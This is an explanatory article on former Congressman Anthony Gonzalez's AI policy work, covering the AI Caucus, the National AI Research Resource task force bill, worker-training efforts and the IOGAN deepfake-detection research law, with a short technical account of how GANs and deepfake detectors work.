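# Anthony Gonzalez and AI Policy in the US Congress, 2019–2023

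## Anthony Gonzalez's career and his posts on AI

Anthony Gonzalez (born 1984) is an American politician and former professional football player. A Republican, he represented Ohio's 16th district in the US House of Representatives from January 2019 to January 2023. He co-chaired the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus (the AI Caucus), a bipartisan group that informs House members about the technology, and was the senior Republican on the House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Task Force). He also led the House bill behind the IOGAN Act, a 2020 law on research into detecting deepfakes, which are video, images or audio that AI has made or altered to seem real. Nearly all of this came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI was still a specialist's subject in Congress. His record therefore gives a fair idea of what a technology-minded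 Republican wanted the government to do about AI before there was much public pressure to act.

Gonzalez earned a degree in philosophy at Ohio State University, where he also played wide receiver. He then spent five years in the National Football League and earned an MBA at Stanford. According to the biography in Ideastream's *A conversation with Congressman Anthony Gonzalez*, he then started a career in the technology industry before moving back to northeast Ohio. He won his seat in November 2018 and became the first Latino to represent Ohio in Congress.

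In December 2019 Gonzalez voted against the first impeachment of President Donald Trump, saying there was not enough evidence. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, he was one of ten House Republicans who voted for the second. The Ohio Republican Party's central committee censured him, and Trump endorsed a former White House aide, Max Miller, for his seat. Ohio was also due to lose a district after the 2020 census, and it eliminated the 16th, which Gonzalez represented. On 16 September 2021 he announced that he would not run in 2022. He had held his two leadership posts on AI for well under a year by then, so he did most of his work in them after announcing his departure.

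### Caucus, committee and task force

Gonzalez held several titles related to AI, and they carried very different powers. A congressional caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest, and it cannot pass or amend a bill. The Congressional Research Service (2019) explains that a caucus registers by sending the Committee on House Administration a letter with its name, purpose, officers and staff contacts, and that at least one officer must be a member of the House. A registered caucus may ask to use the House's internal mail and intranet, but it gets no budget. A later version of the same report adds that, with limited exceptions, members may not spend their office allowances directly on a caucus, give it office space or send its mail free of charge.

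There are therefore many caucuses. The Committee on House Administration's official register, *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026), lists the AI Caucus along with caucuses for Army aviation, the arts, algae and compost.

The Speaker refers each new bill to the House committee whose jurisdiction covers it. The committee's members question witnesses, amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides what the committee takes up. The ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party, leads that party's side but cannot set the agenda.

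No single House committee is responsible for AI, because jurisdiction depends on the field in which it is used. *The Staffer’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a cheat sheet from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, gives the Judiciary Committee as an example. That committee handles copyright and patents through a subcommittee that now has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name. Gonzalez did not sit on Judiciary. Like any member, he could have introduced a bill on AI and copyright, but others would have decided whether it advanced.

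Of the three terms, "task force" is the ambiguous one. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (2021) lists it as a common name for informal groups, which are caucuses in all but name. The AI Task Force was more formal. The Financial Services Committee formed it from its own members, and in May 2021 it had twelve of the committee's 54. It could hold hearings and put witnesses' answers on the public record, but the full committee kept the power to amend and approve bills. It was also unconnected to the House-wide task force on AI, which Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up in February 2024, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. Gonzalez had left more than a year earlier.

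Democrats held the House majority throughout Gonzalez's two terms, so he never chaired a committee and his bills needed Democratic support to advance.

### How a bill becomes law

A member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to committee, and the committee may hold hearings, amend it and report it to the House. If the House passes it, the Senate has to pass the same text, usually after its own committee stage. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and a two-thirds vote in both chambers can override a veto. A bill that has not completed this process when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsor has to introduce it again. This is why many headlines in ProPublica's list of Gonzalez's press releases from early 2021, just after a new Congress began, include the word "reintroduces".

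Jerry McNerney, the California Democrat who co-chaired the AI Caucus with Gonzalez, sponsored H.R. 3723 in 2021 with more Republicans than Democrats behind it. The House passed the bill, but it died in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Senate had received it and referred it to the committee on 24 June 2021, according to *Bill Sponsors*, a page on the bill-tracking service LegiScan.

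One common way for sponsors to improve a bill's chances is to have an ally introduce a matching text, called a companion bill, in the other chamber so that both can work on it at once. *Algorithmic transparency policy* (EPIC, 2017) described an early AI example. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017, which would have created an AI committee at the Commerce Department, and the two co-chairs of the AI Caucus sponsored the companion in the House. The bill did not become law.

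The other way to pass a small bill is to put it inside a large one that Congress is almost certain to pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Gonzalez did this more than once. ProPublica's list includes a release from December 2020 on his priorities in that year's defence act and another from September 2021 on his bills in the House's version of the next one. Being in the House's version didn't make those bills law, since the House and Senate still had to negotiate a common text and provisions often drop out at that stage. This method also makes it harder to tell who deserves credit for a law, because a provision can pass without a separate vote and the bill it came from will look like a failure in the official record.

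### The AI Caucus

In 2017, John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, launched the bipartisan AI Caucus that Gonzalez later led. Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) dates the founding to May. The Office of Congressman John K. Delaney, in *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, also credited Delaney with having "first founded" the caucus in 2015. The House keeps a separate list of caucuses for each Congress, so Delaney may have revived an earlier group of his own under a new registration. Apart from Olson, the members whom Delaney's office named at the launch were all Democrats, among them Anna Eshoo of California.

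The stated purpose of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus is to inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of advances in AI, and to ensure that rapid innovation "benefits Americans as fully as possible". The wording on its website in 2026 is practically the same as in 2017. The statement assumes fast progress and focuses on how to spread the gains. It does not mention regulation. Delaney was a little more wary, and at the launch he spoke of "understandable concern" about existing jobs.

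In practice, the caucus held briefings. A senior vice president from IBM's Watson division attended the first, in June 2017, and Nextgov noted that the caucus, unusually, had no clear legislative agenda. Olson later gave its motto as "Educate then Legislate" in the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus' *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*. The caucus left legislation to members acting in their own names, as Delaney and Olson did with the companion bill of 2017.

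Delaney left Congress in January 2019, and McNerney replaced him as Democratic co-chair of the AI Caucus. In WorkScoop's *AI Caucus could help generate support for much-needed legislation*, McNerney argued that members and their staff would back AI bills, including his own AI in Government Act, once the caucus helped them understand the subject. Under him, the caucus worked on a shared vocabulary for AI with House committees and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. His theory is reasonable but hard to test, because nobody can tell which votes a briefing changed.

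Gonzalez succeeded Olson as the Republican co-chair of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, almost certainly in early 2021. The caucus's page was still on Olson's official website in November 2020, and Olson's term ended on 3 January 2021. *Hanging in the Balance* (Kontzer, 2021) reports on a panel that Gonzalez and McNerney led as co-chairs that spring at GTC, the chipmaker Nvidia's conference. None of the headlines ProPublica collected from those months mentions the appointment, so the exact day remains uncertain. Gonzalez was co-chair for about two years, all within his second term.

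On 18 March 2022 McNerney and Gonzalez announced two vice-chairs of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus: Eshoo, who had been with the caucus since its launch, and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican. In the same announcement, the caucus launched AI Across America, a project to bring AI education, training and research to more parts of the country. The project was more ambitious than the Washington briefings the caucus had started with, but it gave the caucus no new powers.

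As of February 2026 the Committee on House Administration listed four chairs of the AI Caucus: the Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Doris Matsui of California, and the Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and McCaul. Only McCaul was also in the caucus leadership in Gonzalez's time. The title of chair is now mostly useful for drawing attention to a member's public statements. In June 2026 Beyer used it when he criticised an executive order on voluntary government access to new AI models. In his office's statement, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump’s Latest AI Executive Order*, he said the order "falls short" of a credible way to manage the risks.

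The Senate also has an AI caucus. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, formed it in 2019, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page. Ohio Republicans therefore co-chaired both caucuses for two years.

### His committee seats and what they covered

Gonzalez sat on the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology and the Committee on Financial Services during his two terms, according to Ohio State University's *U.S. Rep. Anthony Gonzalez donates papers to Ohio State*. These seats gave him a vote on the text of bills before they reached the House floor.

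| Post | What he could do there | AI questions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Science Committee | Amend bills and vote on them in committee | Federal research funding, technical standards, research on detecting deepfakes |
| Financial Services Committee | Amend bills and vote on them in committee; question regulators | AI in lending, fraud detection and compliance |
| AI Task Force (member, then ranking member in 2021–2022) | Question witnesses; open hearings for the Republican side | Bias in credit models, use of AI by banks and their regulators |
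| AI Caucus (co-chair from early 2021) | Convene briefings; find allies for bills | Any, without a vote on bills |
| Congressional Future Caucus | Meet younger members of both parties | Any, without a vote on bills |

The Science Committee mattered most for making law. Its jurisdiction includes the two agencies to which the IOGAN Act gave work, NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research. Members could work through the committee to fund AI research or commission a technical standard, but rules on how companies handle personal data belong largely to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where McNerney had a seat. The emphasis on research in Gonzalez's record surely reflects some conviction, but it may also partly reflect his committee assignment, and the two are hard to separate.

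Gonzalez's work on the House Financial Services Committee brought him closer to regulation. Banks and lenders were already using statistical models to decide who got credit, under anti-discrimination laws that long predate machine learning, so the committee's AI Task Force dealt with systems already in use. Gonzalez was a member of the task force before he became its senior Republican in 2021. At a hearing on 7 May that year, on racial bias in housing and lending algorithms, he said he was just taking on the role of ranking member. In the transcript, the House Committee on Financial Services' *Equitable Algorithms* (2021), he thanked Patrick McHenry, the full committee's senior Republican, for trusting him with the role. Gonzalez called the task force's chairman, Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, a "thoughtful, bipartisan partner".

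Maxine Waters, who chaired the full committee, said at the same hearing that the task force was looking at the same issues as her Subcommittee on Diversity and Inclusion. Gonzalez served on both, since the biography that Ideastream published lists him as the subcommittee's vice chair. It also lists him as a co-chair of the House China Task Force, an informal group of House Republicans.

The Congressional Future Caucus mattered less. The Millennial Action Project, a non-profit that works with younger legislators, describes an event during the 2021–2022 Congress at which caucus members discussed AI and cyberdefence. Such meetings could help Gonzalez find a Democratic co-sponsor, which he needed as a member of the minority.

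### Since Congress

Gonzalez left the House on 3 January 2023. Published biographies list no employer for him after that date, and it is unclear what work he has done since or whether it involves AI. He gave his congressional papers to Ohio State University, whose archivists planned to open them to researchers and the public in 2024. The collection includes his legislative files and correspondence, which are the most likely place to find out how much of the work on his AI bills was his own.

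## Research computing, worker training and AI Across America

Gonzalez backed three efforts to widen access to technology or training. One was a bill to plan a shared computing system for AI researchers, another took the AI Caucus's work outside Washington, and the third was a bill to let low-income students spend federal grants on short job-training courses. Only the first became law while he was in Congress, as part of another bill.

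### Shared computing for researchers

On 4 June 2020 Gonzalez joined two Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey, in introducing the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act (H.R. 7096). They wanted to help university researchers, who often could not get the computing power and data that AI research had come to depend on.

An AI model learns by repeatedly adjusting its internal settings as it works through examples, and the leading models of the time needed enormous numbers of examples and many expensive chips. A large technology company could spread that cost over its products and collect data from its own users, but a university lab funded by research grants could usually do neither. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), by the federal NAIRR Task Force, found that access to computing and data had become concentrated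 in big companies, rich universities and national laboratories, and that this was drawing talented people out of academia. Interest in the field was growing, with the share of new computer science PhDs in North America who specialised in AI rising from 19 to 25 per cent between 2019 and 2020. The report also noted that the number of new AI companies had fallen even as private investment more than doubled, though that could have other causes.

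The sponsors traced the idea partly to the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it on the technology. According to Inside Tech Media, they cited the March 2020 recommendations in which the commission described China's rising investment in AI and urged Congress to launch a national research resource. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence also did much to develop the concept.

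U.S. Congress' *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020) would direct the head of the NSF to set up a task force of twelve technical experts, four each from the federal government, universities and private organisations. The heads of the NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, or their designees, would co-chair it and pick the other members. The task force would decide whether a national AI research resource (NAIRR) was feasible and advisable, and propose a roadmap for building one. The bill defined the resource as a system offering researchers and students computing power in the same place as AI-ready data sets, along with teaching tools and user support. Keeping the data next to the computers matters because very large data sets are slow and costly to move.

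In its roadmap, the task force had to propose an agency or organisation to run the resource, explain who would oversee it and set measures of success. It also had to describe the technical system, from the user portal to the staff who would manage the data. The task force had to find out what kept researchers from using good government data and recommend solutions, assess security, privacy and civil liberties, and plan how to pay for the resource with federal money and private partnerships. It would have six months from the appointment of its last member to send Congress and the president an interim report, and three more to finish.

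The bill called for a plan and would not have paid for any computers. That was probably sensible politics, since a plan costs little and a member can vote for one without promising to fund its recommendations.

LegiScan's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020) lists nine House sponsors, of whom Gonzalez was the only Republican. He had Republican support in the Senate, where Rob Portman, also of Ohio, introduced the companion bill with Martin Heinrich the same day. MeriTalk reported that nine universities endorsed the measure on 30 June, including Stanford, Princeton and Gonzalez's alma mater, Ohio State. Support from universities as wealthy as Stanford and Princeton may show how far ahead technology companies had moved in computing, or just that few universities turn down subsidised computing.

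H.R. 7096 never got out of the Science Committee, but most of it became law within seven months. Congress included a broader measure, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in the defence authorisation act for 2021, which passed over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. That measure created the task force, whose instructions, as the NAIRR Task Force later quoted them, match those in H.R. 7096 almost word for word. The definition of the resource also matches almost word for word. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Gonzalez, because Eshoo led the House bill and the statement *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, lists the task force among Heinrich's achievements.

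### From task force to operations centre

The task force started work in June 2021 and delivered its final report in January 2023, the month Gonzalez left office. It took about eighteen months, twice as long as H.R. 7096 had allowed between the appointments and the final report. Its members included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google's cloud business.

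They concluded that the country should build the resource and proposed a federation of providers instead of one large government computer. Supercomputing centres, commercial cloud companies and others would supply the machines, and researchers would reach all of them through a single website. One federal agency would house the project, a committee drawn from several agencies would set its direction, and an independent operator would run it daily. Most work would happen in an open zone, while a separate secure zone would hold legally protected data.

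The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million two years apart so that the equipment did not become too outdated. The operator would need another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation would cost $5 million a year.

Some critics opposed the resource altogether. Austin Carson, who founded the non-profit SeedAI and supports the project, recounted their arguments in a talk, *Building AI Across America* (Carson, 2022). They argued that a large company would inevitably capture the resource, or that the resource would fund the wrong kinds of research. The first worry has some force, because a system designed to make researchers less dependent on big technology companies would rent or borrow much of its computing from them. Using many providers reduces the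 risk that one will take over, but does little about dependence on the industry as a whole.

The report had also suggested a pilot to give researchers some computing power while Congress considered the full version. The NSF launched one in January 2024 under an executive order from President Joe Biden, with partners that included Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, but the pilot continued, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. By September 2026, it had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners, according to the NSF.

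The pilot was due to end in January 2026 (Government Executive, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, 2026), but the NSF is now making it a permanent part of its work. On 1 September 2026 the agency announced an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. It will run the national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing and data. The award is worth $35 million over five years (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026), or $7 million a year, little more than a tenth of what the task force thought an operator would need. The two jobs may not match exactly, but the current programme is clearly a good deal smaller than the one the task force designed.

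The resource also still lacks a law of its own. The CREATE AI Act would establish it in statute, with computing, data sets, training and test facilities for AI systems. A Senate committee approved the bill in the 2023–2024 Congress, but it went no further. Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, two of the AI Caucus's current chairs, are leading the House version. Four senators reintroduced theirs on 29 April 2026 (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans*, 2026). The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee that day, and BillTrack50 (2026) showed no further action by June. In September MeriTalk reported that the resource still had no permanent legal status. An agency can close a programme that no statute requires, so the resource Gonzalez helped to start planning in 2020 depends on the NSF's priorities and each year's budget.

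### AI Across America

AI Across America was a looser effort to deal with the same concentration. Gonzalez and Jerry McNerney announced it in March 2022, along with the new vice-chairs of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. The caucus planned to hold forums around the country with SeedAI to help communities get AI education, training and research. In their joint statement, the co-chairs argued that to compete abroad "we have to be competitive across the United States first", and said they wanted to find out quickly what was working and "what we can scale into more communities". The caucus promised to announce specific projects after a period of exploration and before that Congress ended, but it is unclear whether it did.

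SeedAI was about a year old. Carson had worked for Michael McCaul, one of the new vice-chairs, and later at Nvidia before founding it. SeedAI planned to bring together people in a region who were already working on AI without knowing about one another. Carson gave the example of pairing the oil company Shell, which was using AI to predict when equipment would need maintenance, with community college students who were doing the same kind of work.

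Four forums took place in the first year, in Palo Alto, Chicago, Houston and Washington, according to Carson's *Written Comments* to a Senate forum on AI. Stanford's institute was a partner in the first, on 2 June 2022. TheBridge, a network for people in technology and politics, advertised it as a conversation between Eshoo, researchers, advocates and companies such as Google, Meta and Palantir. They would split into smaller groups to talk off the record about topics such as what communities need to build AI and who should test it. The second forum was on Chicago's South Side, where the organisers asked what had already worked for residents and what outsiders who wanted to help had got wrong.

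Houston was convenient for McCaul, whose district was nearby. He and Carson wrote a column for the occasion in InnovationMap, *Now is the time to plan for the future*, which was mostly about funding. Congress had recently passed the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and authorises research spending, and McCaul and Carson wanted Houston to be the first to receive funding.

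Carson hoped that the same law could help build the NAIRR. He reasoned that Congress would find it hard to approve billions of dollars for one national computing system, but that the new law could pay for smaller test centres in many states. Linked together, these could supply most of the computing, and members of Congress would have centres in their own districts to defend. The plan depends on the local centres being built.

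The forums mainly produced contacts and further events. SeedAI turned the project into a series called Hack the Future, with events planned for Tulsa, Houston, Cleveland and Chicago. It also hosted a launch event for the NAIRR task force's final report. In early 2023 it began working with the caucus, the White House and others on a public test of chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where thousands of people tried to get bad responses from them. SeedAI ran a trial with Houston Community College students that March. This is a respectable list for a caucus with no budget, but it comes from the organiser and does not show how many people got training or work because of the project.

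Gonzalez's role after the announcement is unclear. The advertisement for the first forum named Eshoo, and McCaul signed the Houston column, but neither text mentions Gonzalez. None of the four forums was in Ohio. Cleveland was listed only for the follow-on series, after Gonzalez had left Congress.

### The JOBS Act

Gonzalez took up job training well before he led the caucus. In June 2019 he introduced the JOBS Act (Jumpstart Our Businesses by Supporting Students), which Portman and the Virginia Democrat Tim Kaine sponsored in the Senate. The bill would have let students use Pell Grants, federal aid for low-income students that they do not have to repay, for shorter job-training courses. At the time, a course generally had to last at least 15 weeks and include 600 hours of teaching to qualify. The bill would have lowered the minimum to eight weeks and 150 hours.

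In support of the bill, he said that Ohio had more than 152,000 unfilled jobs, 80,700 of which paid over $50,000 a year. The Ohio Star's *Ohio Lawmakers Call for Expanding Financial Aid Access for Technical Education Programs* quotes him as wanting to help people "who don't want to pursue a traditional degree". The president of Stark State College, a community college in northeast Ohio, backed him and said that employers' demand was growing while the supply of students shrank. The figures show that employers were hiring, but not how many of those jobs a person could get after eight weeks of training, which the case for the bill depended on.

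The Department of Education had tested grants for short courses in a randomised experiment. Students offered a grant were about 15 percentage points more likely to enrol in a course and about 9 points more likely to finish one, but these results do not show whether they went on to earn more. Sceptics worried that they would not, because short programmes vary a lot in quality and some lead to jobs that pay little more than the student could have earned anyway. Pell Grants also have a lifetime limit, so a student who uses part of it on a bad course has less left for a good one. The bill's supporters could fairly reply that it covered only courses that trained people for jobs in demand and led to a recognised credential, although such a credential may not raise pay.

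The bill did not pass, and its sponsors tried again in 2021. Congress adopted the idea in July 2025, two and a half years after Gonzalez left, as part of a tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Since 1 July 2026 students have been able to use Workforce Pell Grants for courses that last at least eight but less than 15 weeks and include 150 to 599 hours of teaching. The eight-week and 150-hour minimums are the same as in the JOBS Act, but the new law has stricter quality requirements. At least 70 per cent of a programme's students must finish and at least 70 per cent must find work, and the programme cannot charge more than its graduates gain in earnings.

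### Automation and jobs

When Gonzalez introduced the JOBS Act, which was not an AI bill, he spoke of employers who could not find workers and did not mention automation. Other people connected worker training with automation, sometimes in hearings held by panels he belonged to.

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2019) records a Science subcommittee hearing held in September 2019. Sue Ellspermann, who ran Indiana's community college system, testified that the system had replaced 16-week courses with eight-week ones and that more adults were passing as a result. In response, Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, brought up Pell Grants for such courses. Rebekah Kowalski of the staffing company ManpowerGroup later said that six to eight weeks was about what someone with a full-time job and children could manage. Together,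 they came close to making the case for the JOBS Act as a response to AI. Gonzalez sat on the subcommittee but was not among the three members who took a turn before the chairwoman began a second round of questions.

In December that year the AI Task Force held a hearing on automation in finance. Its chairman, Bill Foster, cited an estimate that technology would eliminate about 200,000 American banking jobs over the next decade. Marcos Lopez de Prado, an investment researcher at Cornell University, testified that many finance workers would lose their jobs because nobody had trained them to work alongside algorithms. Gonzalez had joined the task force by then, but the hearing transcript, *Robots on Wall Street* (House Committee on Financial Services, 2020), does not list him as present.

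Gonzalez seems to have made no public statement of his own about what AI would do to jobs. ProPublica collected the headlines of his press releases from late 2020 to May 2022, which include one on the JOBS Act and another on a visit to Cuyahoga Community College to promote a certificate in warehouse and supply-chain technology. None mentions AI and employment together, though the full releases might. The closest he came was the joint statement on AI Across America, which presents AI as something more communities should learn to build and does not mention workers it might displace. From what he did say, he appears to have thought that Ohio's workers lacked skills for jobs that already existed, which was an easy view to hold in 2019, when employers were struggling to hire.

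## The IOGAN Act and the detection of deepfakes

Gonzalez contributed more to the IOGAN Act, a deepfake research law, than to any other AI law. It became Public Law 116-258 in December 2020. Its full name, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, refers to the generative adversarial network (GAN), the technique behind many of the most convincing fake images of the time.

### How a GAN works

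Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into, say, a picture of a face. The discriminator receives a picture, which may be a photograph or the generator's work, and outputs the probability that it is a photograph. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. Goodfellow's team wrote the contest as a single formula:

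`min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]`

Here x is a real picture, z is the random input, G(z) is the picture the generator makes from it, and D is the discriminator's probability that a picture is real. E is an average over many examples. The total rises when the discriminator gives high probabilities to real pictures and low ones to fakes, so training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it.

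If the generator stays fixed, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) for a picture x, where p(x) is how likely x is among real photographs and q(x) is how likely it is among the generator's pictures. If x is three times as likely among photographs as among the generator's pictures, the output is 3/4. The generator does best when its pictures have the same distribution as the photographs. Then p and q are equal for every picture, so the discriminator always outputs 1/2 and can do no better than chance.

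That limit applies to any detector that examines only the image. Real generators don't reach it because their data and size are limited, so they leave traces. Better forgeries leave less evidence for a detector to use.

A published detector can also help forgers. A forger with a copy can use it as an extra discriminator and train a generator until its fakes pass, and one without a copy can run many fakes through the detector and post those it misses. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid attacked a detector with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With full access to the detector, they reduced its AUC to 0.0005 by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which no viewer would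 notice. Without any access, they reduced it to 0.22.

Watermarking solves part of the problem. The company that runs a generator adds a hidden signal to everything the generator makes, to distinguish its pictures from photographs. But this works only if the company cooperates, and a forger may be able to remove the signal.

### From a defence amendment to a law

Gonzalez began with the House's annual defence bill, to which he and Norma Torres, a California Democrat, offered an amendment in July 2019. As filed, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116-19* (Torres, 2019) gave the defence secretary 180 days to brief Congress on the department's work against deepfakes, including how well adversaries could make them and whether the department could share its detection tools with the public. It also moved $5 million from an Air Force personnel and pay system to media forensics research.

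The House included the amendment in its bill, but what happened next is unclear. *Torres Passes Four Provisions in National Defense Authorization Act* (2019), from the office of Congresswoman Norma Torres, lists the deepfake measure among her provisions in the final version but does not mention the $5 million. A summary of the signed law on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, lists two deepfake provisions, which include a report on foreign use of the technology and a duty to warn Congress about foreign deepfakes aimed at elections. It does not mention the briefing. Negotiators sometimes move a request like this into the statement that accompanies a bill, which might explain the difference.

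Gonzalez introduced the IOGAN bill, H.R. 4355, on 17 September 2019 with the Democrats Haley Stevens of Michigan and Katie Hill of California and the Republican Jim Baird of Indiana. The Science Committee took it up eight days later. According to Biometric Update's *Senate deepfake bill introduced after House passes companion legislation*, Don Beyer added the research on watermarking and Jennifer Wexton, a fellow Virginia Democrat, added the research on public understanding. Both additions are among the more useful parts of the law. At a hearing the next day, committee members gasped at a deepfake of Beyer and the Republican Michael Waltz.

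The House passed the bill by voice vote on 9 December 2019, under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Only the committee's chairwoman, Eddie Bernice Johnson, and its senior Republican, Frank Lucas, spoke in the debate (Congressional Record, 2019). Both praised Gonzalez's leadership, and neither spoke against the bill.

H.R. 4355 then stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee, and its companion, S. 2904, became law instead. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, had introduced S. 2904 on 20 November 2019. The committee rewrote it in May 2020, and the Senate passed it without objection on 18 November. The House passed it on 8 December, and President Trump signed it on 23 December, according to LegiScan's *US SB2904*. The Senate bill was introduced two months after Gonzalez's and was nearly identical to it at the time, and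 Cortez Masto's office credited Stevens and Gonzalez with the House version in its announcement. It seems fair to credit the House sponsors with the design and the Senate sponsors with getting it enacted.

### What the law requires

The *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (U.S. Congress, 2020) gives the NSF the broadest role. The agency must support competitively awarded research on manipulated content, which "may include" forensic tools, watermarking, how people engage with fakes, and how to teach the public to recognise them. It can coordinate grants with the research agencies of the military and the intelligence services.

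NIST must support research on the measurements and standards needed to build detection tools. This work is probably just as important, because two detectors are hard to compare unless someone tests them on the same material in the same way. NIST must also consult companies, universities and others, and consider whether a lasting partnership could develop voluntary standards. Gonzalez generally preferred voluntary standards to binding rules for AI.

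Within a year, the heads of both agencies had to report jointly to Congress on whether they could work with private companies, including digital media firms, to detect fakes. The report also had to include any policy recommendations.

The enacted text differs in a few places from the one the House passed in 2019. The House version listed "the ethics of the technology" among the subjects for social research, and the final law does not, although Gonzalez had promoted his bill as funding research on "the science and ethics of deepfakes". The omission has little practical effect because the list only covers what the research may include, and the NSF can still fund work on ethics. The final law also adds a finding that researchers need to be able to trace where digital files come from, and it sends the joint report to four panels instead of two. The two added are the House and Senate appropriations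 subcommittees that handle science, which would have to find the money for any recommendation.

The law's weak point is that it authorises no money. *Deepfakes*, a summary by Future Caucus, the network behind the congressional group that Gonzalez and Stevens co-chaired, describes the House bill as providing "increased funding", but neither the House text nor the law contains a sum. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $6 million over 2020–2025 if Congress chose to appropriate it, nearly all for ten new NIST employees at about $175,000 a year each. The office expected no significant cost at the NSF because the agency was "already carrying out the required activities", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020).

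### The case for a research bill

Gonzalez argued for the bill mainly on grounds of national security. In his press release, *Bipartisan Group Introduces New Bill to Combat "Deepfake" Technology, Promote National Security*, reproduced by Vote Smart, he said he wanted to stop "scammers and foreign entities" from harming the public. His office was particularly worried that foreign governments would use fake videos to shift American opinion. In committee he recalled the scene in which Forrest Gump shakes hands with past presidents. Only a big Hollywood studio could afford that effect in the 1990s, and Gonzalez argued that cheap computing had since made it available to many more people.

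The same release included endorsements from two think tanks. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation wrote that the bill "wisely avoids prescriptive rules" for a technology with legitimate uses, which he correctly expected to become part of ordinary video-editing software. R Street, a free-market think tank, liked the research on detection and on how people react to fake media, but did not comment on the absence of rules.

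Research alone does not stop abuse. Even with a better detector available, websites would not have to use it, and people who make fakes would face no new penalty. Better detection also does little about the most common abuse. A 2019 study, which the Office of Senator Durbin (2025) cited when proposing tougher rules, found that 96 per cent of deepfake videos were pornography made without the consent of the person shown. Gonzalez's release does not mention this. The person shown usually already knows that the video is fake, and a label confirming it would not undo the humiliation.

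Research was a reasonable place to start, as long as somebody followed it up. Detection matters for the harms Gonzalez had in mind, because a fake video of a general or a cloned voice asking for a bank transfer works only while people believe it. In 2019 Congress also knew little about what a sensible rule would look like, and a ban on misleading videos would have raised First Amendment problems.

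### What the agencies did

The NSF and NIST had until 23 December 2021 to deliver their joint report. It is unclear whether they did. The law sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

It is also hard to find work that either agency did only because of the law. The House committee had acknowledged that the NSF was already funding research on manipulated content through its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace and Robust Intelligence programmes, and NIST had projects on the performance of GANs before the bill passed. Both agencies have continued to work in the field. In 2024 NIST began GenAI, a series of tests in which some teams produce AI content and others try to detect it. That November it published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, a survey of watermarking, detection and ways of recording where a file came from. The survey closely resembles the work the IOGAN Act was meant to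 encourage, but NIST wrote it in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

The law probably helped both agencies justify work they already wanted to do. It provided no new money and set no enforceable deadline, so it probably did little more.

### From GANs to diffusion models

In June 2020, while S. 2904 was pending in the Senate, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley published a paper showing that a diffusion model could produce high-quality images. To train one, engineers add random noise to pictures and teach a neural network to remove it. The network then makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model needs no discriminator. The paper helped diffusion models overtake GANs within about two years as the usual way to generate images from a written description.

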